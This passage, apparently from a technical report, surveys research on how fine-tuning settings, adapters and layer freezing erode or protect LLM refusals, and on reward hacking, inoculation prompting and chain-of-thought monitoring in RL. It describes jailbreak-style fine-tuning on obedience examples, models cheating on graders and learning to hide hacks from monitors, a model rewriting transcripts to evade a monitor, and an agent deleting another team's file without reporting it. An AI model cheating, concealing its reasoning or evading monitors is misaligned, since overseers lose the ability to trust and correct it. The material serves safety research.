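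More epochs clearly made the model more harmful when the examples taught obedience. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None contained anything toxic, and OpenAI's moderation software flagged none of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on these examples, gave harmful responses 7.3 per cent of the time after three epochs, 49.1 per cent after five and 87.3 per cent after ten.

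### How much better settings help

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor settings cause much of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers tried batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, learning rates of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and gradient accumulation over 1 to 20 batches. They added epochs where the model learned slowly. For a Llama model with a billion weights, they used much lower learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

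They gave each model 520 harmful requests and searched the answers for refusal phrases, as Hossain and colleagues did. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 to 5. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores out of 10. These are the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Training data | Settings | Harmful responses | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 16.0% | 4.46 |
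| Dolly | Best found | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best found | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Phrase lists are a crude measure, but the average harmfulness grade that GPT-4o assigned also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34 on Dolly, so the improvement is probably real. Better settings also helped two models from other developers, cutting harmful responses from 63 to 13 per cent in a Qwen model and from 49 to 18 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-3.

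However, all three models with tuned settings scored 5 to 9 points lower on harmless prompts than their default versions. Tuning also did little against jailbreaks. The tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers to 49 per cent of them, down from 58 per cent.

MT-Bench is a weak check on whether the models learned their task. Qi and colleagues cite an official score of 6.27 for Llama 2 7B before any fine-tuning, which is higher than every fine-tuned score in the table. Different judges gave these scores, so the comparison is rough, but a run that learned almost nothing would probably score well on both measures. A developer who wants a model to learn something from Dolly would need to test for that directly.

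Settings that are dangerous with one harmless dataset can be fine with a different one. When Kim and colleagues trained on samples of Orca, another instruction dataset, harmful responses stayed at or below 0.2 per cent.

Their other remedy, weight averaging, keeps a running average of the weights:

average = m × previous average + (1 − m) × current weights

The average starts from the original model and is meant to stay close to it. Setting m to 0.25 gave the Dolly result in the table. Setting it to 0.4 left no harmful answers, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. The formula doesn't explain such a large effect. With m at 0.25, each step keeps only a quarter of the previous average, so after ten steps the starting weights make up about a millionth of the average, which should be almost identical to the current weights. The code may retain the original weights in some other way, so a team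 that copies only the formula should check that it works.

When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, a noise level at which MT-Bench scores were still falling slowly. The MT-Bench scores, like the MMLU scores in Hossain and colleagues' runs, gave little warning that refusals were being lost.

### A sweep of 108 combinations

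The searches so far started with a model that already refused harmful requests and were meant to preserve that behavior. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, started instead with a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights that had been fine-tuned only on Alpaca and had no safety training. They trained it on 1,200 harmful requests paired with safe answers, many of which began with a refusal.

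They tried every combination of six learning rates (10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵), one to three epochs, and six batch sizes (8 to 256 examples per step across eight processors). By the distance formula, training at the highest learning rate for three epochs with the smallest batch size could move a weight about 4,800 times as far as training at the lowest rate for one epoch with the largest.

In this search, training too little is also dangerous, because a model that barely changes never learns to refuse. Training too much can cause over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Li and colleagues measured unsafe answers on two public benchmarks, each with its own classifier as judge. They measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts from a set called XSTest, counting answers that matched a list of refusal phrases. If u is the unsafe rate and r the over-refusal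 rate, the combined score is

F1 = 2(1 − u)(1 − r) / ((1 − u) + (1 − r)).

A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything harmfully.

Li and colleagues plot the spread in both rates but do not tabulate it. They describe performance on the combined score as consistently good, but they measured over-refusal for only 60 of the 108 combinations, none of which used the two highest learning rates, where a problem seems most likely. The best combination was a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 8 examples per step and two epochs. That learning rate and batch size were the lowest tested, so a better combination may lie outside the range.

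A separate experiment shows why the score needs both parts. When Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on 2,400 safety examples alone, it gave unsafe answers only 2 per cent of the time on average, but it refused 56 per cent of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke over-refusal. The model would have scored well in a search that minimised only harmful answers.

### When the data teaches bad behaviour

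Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a model trained on a different learning-rate schedule could learn to give bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during the run. Some runs lowered it along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others raised and lowered it in cycles.

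They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss on the bad advice also gave better-aligned answers to other questions. The largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harm, and about 4 points on 200 everyday questions. It reached 17 points on a set of only 24 questions, but gaps on so small a set are mostly noise. Taking the largest gap among many pairs exaggerates any difference, so the small gaps on the two larger sets are fairly strong evidence that no schedule gave a better trade-off between learning the bad advice and staying aligned on other questions.

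The loss predicted the alignment score much better, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions. Runs that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly generally gave worse answers elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues ran the schedule experiment on only one model and one dataset, and they trained only adapters, not all the model's weights.

Extra training can also defeat a safeguard that worked at first. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, 40 per cent of its answers on a general test were misaligned. They then identified 20 features, or patterns in the model's activations, that could both cause misalignment and repair it. They added a penalty to the loss:

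total loss = task loss + λ × Σ max(0, feature now − feature in the original model)²

This version applies to features that grow stronger as a model becomes misaligned. For features that weaken, the order of subtraction is reversed. At a high λ of 10⁵, misalignment fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers became incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended.

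Misalignment gradually came back over further epochs, even with strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for features on a relapsed model and found new ones in the same layer that could also steer it towards misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. Training had apparently produced another way to fit the bad advice. An agent that adds epochs after a safeguard has passed its test therefore needs to repeat the test.

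### Why both results can hold

Kim and colleagues found that settings matter a great deal, while Zhang and colleagues found that the schedule hardly matters once the loss is equal. These results are compatible because damage depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Let h be the direction that most increases harmful answers. For small changes,

change in harmfulness ≈ h · (final weights − starting weights).

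Learning a task from harmless data probably requires little movement along h. Much of the movement that occurs is incidental, and smaller steps or larger batches can reduce it while the model still learns. When the training data is bad advice, moving along h helps lower the loss, so every run that learns the advice also makes the model more harmful.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers some support for this account. It tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that refusals weakened as the weights drifted further towards "danger" directions. Qi and colleagues' most extreme experiment shows how much the direction of drift matters. Five steps on ten openly harmful examples raised Llama's harmful-response rate to 50 per cent, while about 390 steps on Alpaca raised it to 16 per cent.

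One of Kim and colleagues' results seems to contradict this explanation. When they trained on Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples, better settings cut harmful responses from 46 per cent to zero without changing the MT-Bench score. But MT-Bench doesn't test whether the model adopted the obedient identity, and the model trained with better settings may have stayed safe because it didn't learn that identity. Learning less from the training data could also explain some of the improvement on Dolly, because Kim and colleagues compared runs by MT-Bench score, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared them by training loss.

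### Limits for an automated search

A search program or agent can choose these three settings within limits once a person has approved the data. The limits below are for fine-tuning all the weights of a model that already refuses harmful requests. They are judgements based on experiments with mostly small models, and a team should adjust them as it gets its own results.

| Quantity | The search may explore | A person must approve |
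|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | From a tenth of the developer's recommended value up to that value (2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama 2 7B) | Anything higher |
| Examples per step | 64 to 256 | Fewer than 64 |
| Epochs | 1 to 3 | More than 3 |
| Sum of the learning rates over all steps | Up to the total in the last run that passed the safety test | Anything higher |

The last row catches combinations of values that each look modest but together make a very long run. For its first run, a team can take the total from the developer's recommended settings. The learning-rate limit has to be relative because suitable rates vary with the model. Kim and colleagues' values for a smaller Llama, for example, are much lower. Adapters usually need higher rates, so they need a separate limit.

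Every candidate should be tested for safety, even those with poor task scores, because comparing them all helps show how the settings affect safety. The test needs several hundred harmful requests and a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. It should also reuse the questions on other subjects from the trial of the data. Qi and colleagues found that requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were especially likely to succeed after fine-tuning on harmless data, so the test should cover those subjects well.

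*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a substantial fraction of prompts. The test report should therefore also count the requests that the old model refused and the new one answers.

A person must not approve the search's winning settings using the same requests that the search used to choose them. Suppose that 108 runs all have a true harmful-response rate of 10 per cent, and that their measured rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest measured rate would typically be about 2.5 per cent, which would look like a fourfold improvement. The model should be retrained several times with the winning settings, using a different seed each time, and tested on requests held out from the search.

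The search should stop if the harmful-response rate keeps rising as the loss on held-out task examples falls, no matter which settings lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern with bad financial advice, and it suggests that the problem is in the data. More trials would then only find models that have learned less or that scored well on the test by chance, so a person should re-examine the data.

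If the harmful-response rate rises with the learning rate while the task loss stays level, the steps are probably too large, and the search can continue at lower learning rates. When the best candidate is at the edge of the permitted range, as in Li and colleagues' sweep, the program should report this and let a person decide whether to extend the range.

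## Choosing which weights may change

Once the data and the learning rate are fixed, a person or an automated system still has to choose which weights training may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Layer freezing keeps the weights in some layers fixed and trains the rest. Adapter methods freeze all the original weights and train only newly added ones. The coding agents in PostTrainBench mostly made this choice out of habit.

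Engineers usually pick adapters to save memory, but several research groups have tried to protect refusals by limiting which weights can change, or in which directions. Some of their methods preserve refusals with little loss of task skill. Freezing the layers that seem to matter for refusals fails once the data contains many harmful examples.

### What an adapter changes

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, replaces a weight matrix W with

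W + (α/r)BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, they together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, under 1 per cent of those in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, the engineer can merge the adapter into W, and the model then takes no more compute to run than before.

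A small number of trained weights can still make a large change, because the ratio of alpha to rank (α/r) multiplies their effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used two adapter settings in *An Emergent Mirage*. One had rank 1 and alpha 256, which gives a multiplier of 256, and the other had rank 32 and alpha 64, which gives a multiplier of 2. The rank-32 adapter sums 32 pieces, which narrows the gap between the total changes but is unlikely to close it.

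Early in a run, the size of the change grows roughly in proportion to

learning rate × α/r.

The two learning rates in these experiments, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, differ by a factor of two, but multiplying each by its run's alpha/rank ratio gives about 0.005 and 0.00002, a 256-fold difference. A reviewer therefore needs to see the learning rate, rank and alpha together. An agent that raises the rank from 8 to 32 without changing alpha also cuts the ratio to a quarter, perhaps unintentionally.

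Using a small adapter doesn't by itself preserve a model's refusals. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples. The model failed to refuse 95.8 per cent of harmful requests after training with rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices per layer, compared with 95.5 per cent after full fine-tuning.

### Where refusals come from

Safety training may mostly affect how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that, on harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of chat models differed from those of their base versions much more over the first few tokens than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment. Llama 2's base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests. When the researchers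 made its answers start with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4 per cent. The chat model, given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

This helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly. Six fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful-response rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. Qi, Panda and colleagues then changed the loss so that training could not easily move the probabilities of the first five tokens away from the original model's. After training on the harmful examples with this loss, the rate was 4.6 per cent. On harmless mathematics data, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent but did not lower a Gemma model's accuracy.

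Shallow alignment gives no guidance on which layers to freeze, because every layer helps to compute the first token. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the relevant weights in two pairs of matching models by copying parts of the safety-trained model into the one without that training. Each transformer layer has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately. In one pair, copying the MLP matrices restored 27 of 30 refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, while copying the attention matrices restored 10. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block of MLP matrices in all six of the researchers' searches.

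MLP matrices contain several times as many weights as attention matrices in these models, which may partly explain their advantage. The blocks also interacted. In five of the six searches, copying more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, which would be odd if each block added to refusals independently. Hsu and colleagues' adapters removed refusals without changing any MLP matrix, so changes to other weights can evidently destroy a behaviour that MLP weights can restore.

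### Four ways to protect them

The simplest protection is to freeze the layers that seem responsible for refusals. SPPFT, which Shen Li and colleagues published in 2025, looks for a run of middle layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It sets the gradients of those layers to zero during fine-tuning and trains the rest. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPPFT largely preserved refusals in its original tests, which used ordinary instructions and data with hidden triggers.

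Safe LoRA instead edits the adapter after training, and needs no extra data:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V, is what the developer's post-training changed.
2. Compute a projected version of the adapter's update, CΔW, where ΔW is the update and C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. (‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.)
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the original update and the projected one.
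4. If the similarity is below a threshold, use the projected update for that layer. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The threshold is another setting to choose. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11 per cent of the adapted layers in Llama 2 and 35 per cent in Llama 3, and projecting more layers tended to lower task scores. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied the method to four models, trying thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

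C also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. The exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, gives the identity matrix whenever V is square and invertible, so in that case it would leave the update unchanged. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking the update. Lee and colleagues compared a similar projection with simply shrinking the update by a matched amount. The projection worked better against ordinary harmful fine-tuning but no better against two attacks designed to defeat repairs.

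AsFT applies a related idea during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, also start from the difference between the chat and base models, but add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

C projects onto the alignment direction, and I − C projects onto all the directions perpendicular to it. A larger λ penalizes weight changes in those other directions more heavily. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked, but accuracy dropped above 10. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. This is weak support, because almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a useful update is probably nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction too. The penalty may work partly by keeping the whole update small.

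LoX acts before fine-tuning, which makes it suitable for a developer who is about to release a model's weights. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the change that safety training made to each matrix and split it into directions, ordered by size. They find the smallest number of top directions, k, that is enough to restore the model's refusals, then exaggerate the change along them:

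new weights = base weights + safety change + c × (safety change along the top k directions)

For a Llama 2 model, k was 6 and c was 1.25. The idea is to give the model a large enough safety margin that later training doesn't make it unsafe again.

The table gives one result for each method that has a comparable task score. The tests and judges differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

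| Method, model and training data | Harmful answers without and with protection | Task score without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First-token constraint, Llama 2, dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Safe LoRA, Llama 2, dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 |
| AsFT, Llama 2, news classification with 10% harmful examples | 17.6% → 4.0% | 84.3 → 84.3 |
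| LoX, Llama 2, school mathematics | 11% → 0% | 37.1 → 36.5 |

The drawbacks are small here, but each method has worse cases. When Hsu and colleagues trained a model only on harmful examples and projected every layer, its scores returned almost exactly to what they were before training. That is good when the data is harmful, but it suggests that projecting every layer mostly undoes the fine-tuning.

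LoX's effect depended heavily on how much safety training the model had received. On Qi, Zeng and colleagues' ten obedience examples, it cut harmful answers from 84.3 to 42.3 per cent in a Llama model aligned with 65,600 examples, but raised them from 69.3 to 81.3 per cent in one aligned with 22,500. For one Mistral model, Perin and colleagues had to reduce c to 0.5 because larger values produced nonsense.

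### Methods compared on the same data

Yang and colleagues tested several protections on Llama 2, using the same adapter rank and training data for each. They fine-tuned the model on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data, and averaged the results.

| Method | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 35.5% | 63.1 |
| Added safety examples | 13.6% | 59.9 |
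| Safe LoRA | 14.5% | 62.2 |
| AsFT | 6.9% | 65.6 |

AsFT did best on both measures, but its own developers ran the comparison, and Safe LoRA's results depend on its threshold. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found mixed results for Safe LoRA at equal task skill, which is another reason not to expect the same ranking on every model. Even with AsFT, 14.4 per cent of answers were harmful after training on school mathematics.

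A different comparison tested whether the fine-tuning method itself affects how easily refusals disappear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained four chat models on up to 390 harmful questions using six methods. Four of the methods imitate example answers:

- LoRA, with rank 16 and alpha 32
- QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at lower precision
- AdaLoRA, which gives more important matrices a higher rank
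- IA3, which trains only vectors that rescale some of the model's internal signals

The other two, DPO and ORPO, are preference methods, and here the harmful answer counted as the preferred one. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer directly.

ORPO made the models most unsafe and was the only method that worked on Google's Gemma 2. IA3 had little effect on safety. LoRA needed the least data, with 13 examples enough to compromise every model except Gemma 2. It also reduced general ability the most, lowering the average score on four benchmarks from 74.7 to 68.5. The average was 74.4 with IA3 and 73.6 with ORPO.

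These results don't show that IA3 is a safe way to fine-tune. The training data consisted entirely of harmful answers, so a method that learns very little from any data would look just as safe. The comparison also left out full fine-tuning, and the two preference methods used a lower learning rate than the others. The comparison does show that the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of weights. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to repair the damaged models, DPO restored safety best but made the models somewhat less capable. Trying to repair Gemma 2 after an attack had failed sometimes made it less safe.

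Rao and colleagues also used their two adapter settings to test for emergent misalignment. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the sequence with risky and safe advice swapped. The model became misaligned with both settings, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular rank. The learning rate and the choice of matrices changed along with rank and alpha, so the experiment can't show which of the four makes the misalignment worse.

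Repairing the model was less reliable than misaligning it. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and more risky advice then failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they returned to risky advice. They conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. That seems too broad, since they reproduced the original effect, and the length difference mainly undermines claims about how easy it is to reverse. Anyone who repairs a model with good examples should match their length to the bad ones before trusting the result.

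### Training around the frozen layers

The general objection to freezing layers is that training can still produce the same behaviour through the unfrozen ones, much as it got around Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty.

Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models. They first trained each model on 100 harmful examples, which removed its refusals. Then they ran the damaged model alongside the original and copied the original's internal state into it, one layer at a time. Refusals returned abruptly at a certain depth, around layer 17 of 32 in a Llama model. This seemed to identify the part of the network to protect, so they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training.

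Freezing these layers didn't preserve the models' refusals. The models had refused at least 91 per cent of harmful requests before training, and none refused more than 3 per cent afterwards. When Lee and colleagues repeated the copying test on the Llama model, refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28, well above the frozen layers. Freezing the layers recommended in the SPPFT paper also failed on four other models, which ended up refusing between 0 and 19 per cent of harmful requests. Training only the first four layers reduced refusals to 32 per cent or less in all six models.

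Freezing did change the content of the answers somewhat. A safety classifier rated fewer of every model's answers unsafe, and the share of answers that neither refused nor seemed harmful rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Many of these included a legal or ethical warning. Two Olmo models also kept a good part of their refusals when only the last one or two layers could change, though training so few layers would probably limit useful learning as well.

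Freezing was much more useful when there were fewer harmful examples. The Llama model still refused at close to its normal rate after 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. After training on a mixed dataset in which 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, it refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and still learned its task. At 15 per cent, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against a few harmful examples that a filter missed. It can't make up for a dataset with many of them, and an attacker who controls the data can add more.

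The same weakness affects a repair that works on the adapter's directions. Lee and colleagues found that removing the two largest directions from a harmful update restored most refusals in four models after short runs that had trained only attention matrices. The repair recovered 99 per cent of the Llama model's original refusal rate, but 74 per cent when the adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer, and only 35 per cent after eight epochs instead of three. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, and an agent might make either one in an ordinary search for a better task score.

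### Limits for adapter settings

A search program can reasonably choose the rank if it also reports alpha and keeps learning rate × α/r at or below the value in the last run that passed the safety test. This gives adapters the separate limit that the learning-rate table did not specify. The limit is only a rough guide, because the rank and the number of adapted matrices also affect the total change.

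A person should approve any switch between adapters and full fine-tuning, any change in which layers or matrices train, and any change that weakens a protection, such as a lower Safe LoRA threshold or a smaller λ in AsFT. After any of these changes, the team should repeat the safety test on the weights that users will get, with the adapter merged and any projection applied.

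## Deciding what the reward measures and what the grader can read

A reviewer can read the example answers before fine-tuning starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so a reviewer can't read them in advance. Frozen layers and adapters limit which weights can change, but the reward determines how they change. Two decisions about the reward can change behaviour far outside the task: whether the model can pass the task by cheating, and whether its score depends on its chain of thought.

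### From a score to a change in the weights

In GRPO, the method that Hugging Face's trainer implements, the software compares the reward for answer i, rᵢ, with the rewards for the whole group of answers to the same question. The result is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Leaving aside some refinements that keep training stable, the optimiser then changes the weights by

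η × the average over the group of Aᵢ × ∇ log p(answer i).

η is the learning rate, and ∇ log p(answer i) is the direction that makes answer i more probable. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming problem. Seven are honest failures that score 0, and one rewrites the test file and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 2.6. If three honest attempts had also passed, its advantage would have been only 1. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve honestly. An agent that makes the problems harder to speed up learning may strengthen this effect without changing the grader.

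The answer in this formula includes the chain of thought. The answer's log-probability is a sum over every token the model wrote, and in the basic method all those tokens share one advantage, so any habit that tends to appear in high-scoring answers can become more common, even if it contributed nothing to the score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal way to measure such pressures, so developers can trace a bad trait to the part of training that encouraged it. Most current arguments about why a trait became more common are qualitative.

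### Finding tasks that a model can pass by cheating

Anthropic searches for these tasks before training starts. It checks each environment (a task together with its files, tools and grader) for possible reward hacks and for prompts whose instructions don't match what the grader rewards. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that this process caught numerous faults but missed some. The model did some reward hacking during training, and the company believes it has reduced the direct effects but not eliminated them.

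Software also monitors the training episodes. Anthropic tested a main component of this software on realistic reward hacks, and it flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The hacks it missed included completing only the part of a task that the grader would check, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Both look much like ordinary mediocre work, so a person reading the transcripts might miss them too.

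Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some transcripts of cheating to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack. After up to 50 attempts, with Mythos Preview able to read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor missed about 40 per cent. Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically harsh because it never trains models against this monitor. That reason would no longer hold if somebody let a research agent tune the reward while reading the monitor's output.

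The company therefore keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. If the monitor flags a hack, staff look for the fault in the environment and fix it. For subtler problems, they build a small test that recreates the behaviour and use it to develop a remedy. They train on a different kind of data from that used in the test or the original monitoring, so the original monitoring remains a held-out test of whether the remedy worked.

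Models still differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. The figures suggest that frequent cheating is avoidable, but we can't tell from them which training choices account for the gap.

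### One line in the training prompt

In an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Changing one line of the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this broader misalignment. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

Similarly, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment scores rose clearly in runs where the model learned to hack its reward and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. But when the training prompt presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, models that hacked scored about the same as those that never had.

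The explanation may be the same as in Betley and colleagues' experiments, where training on insecure code didn't misalign models if users had requested the code for teaching. If the user has permitted the shortcut, taking it isn't a sign of bad character, so training on it is less likely to strengthen bad character.

Merely teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable does not work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested training on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with alignment. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but the documents did not protect it from becoming misaligned. Asking a model about its views on cheating is therefore a poor way to predict how learning to cheat will affect it.

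Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't stop it from cheating during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had to write an arithmetic expression in one file but could also alter the file that checked it. When the training prompt included an inoculating line, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the cheating almost disappeared.

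That result is encouraging, but it also means that the cheating depends on the prompt. A user might bring it back by accidentally writing something similar to the training line. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Testers should therefore check the model both without the line and with several paraphrases of it, including on tasks unrelated to code.

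Inoculation prompts can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitoring missed some hacks, one of them because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible. Anthropic treats these prompts as a backup to fixing the environment, which seems the right order. A search program that compared prompts only by reward would not favor a line for reducing misalignment, and might delete it to save tokens.

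### Why scoring the reasoning can hide it

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch cheating that doesn't show in the final answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study, OpenAI found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by the stronger o3-mini by reading its reasoning, and that this could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the reward and penalising whatever it caught produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light, but under enough pressure models learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

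The advantage formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that two of the eight attempts at the programming problem cheat, the six honest attempts fail, and only one of the cheating attempts mentions the plan in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning gives that attempt 0 and the silent one 1. The silent attempt then has an advantage of 2.6 and the other seven attempts each have −0.4, so the update reinforces only silent cheating.

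Anthropic tried to avoid this incentive when it added environments that penalise agents for exceeding their permissions or destroying things to get round an obstacle. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, so misbehaving covertly brings no extra reward. Some episodes start after the misbehaviour has happened, which trains the model to admit what went wrong.

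Most developers now try to keep the model's reasoning out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to read this reasoning fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The three largest American developers have nevertheless each reported a case in which the reward depended on text that should not have affected it.

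### Google's small training run

Google's case has the clearest measurements. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The company's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run afterwards to estimate the effect of such a mistake.

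*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor's input would have contained fewer warning words even as the model cheated more. The monitor could still have caught most of the hacks, since the model continued to mention nearly two thirds of them.

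Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the reasoning from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other one. Two runs can't rule out chance, but they differ in the direction the formula predicts.

### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's error affected models that people use. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical fault gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases, the code included preference models, which score how good a response seems. The fault occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems.

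The same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of at least three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

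Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger fault changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the fault had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its choice of words on those problems. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves out things that a grader might dislike.

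Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that the repetition matters more than this particular fault. It guesses that many teams were building environments and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a few hours' work would have exposed the problem in the earlier models, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check for new environments in a couple of weeks. Redwood admits that these are an outsider's guesses, and that Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, so staff may have taken more care with other safeguards.

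### OpenAI's scan and what it could rule out

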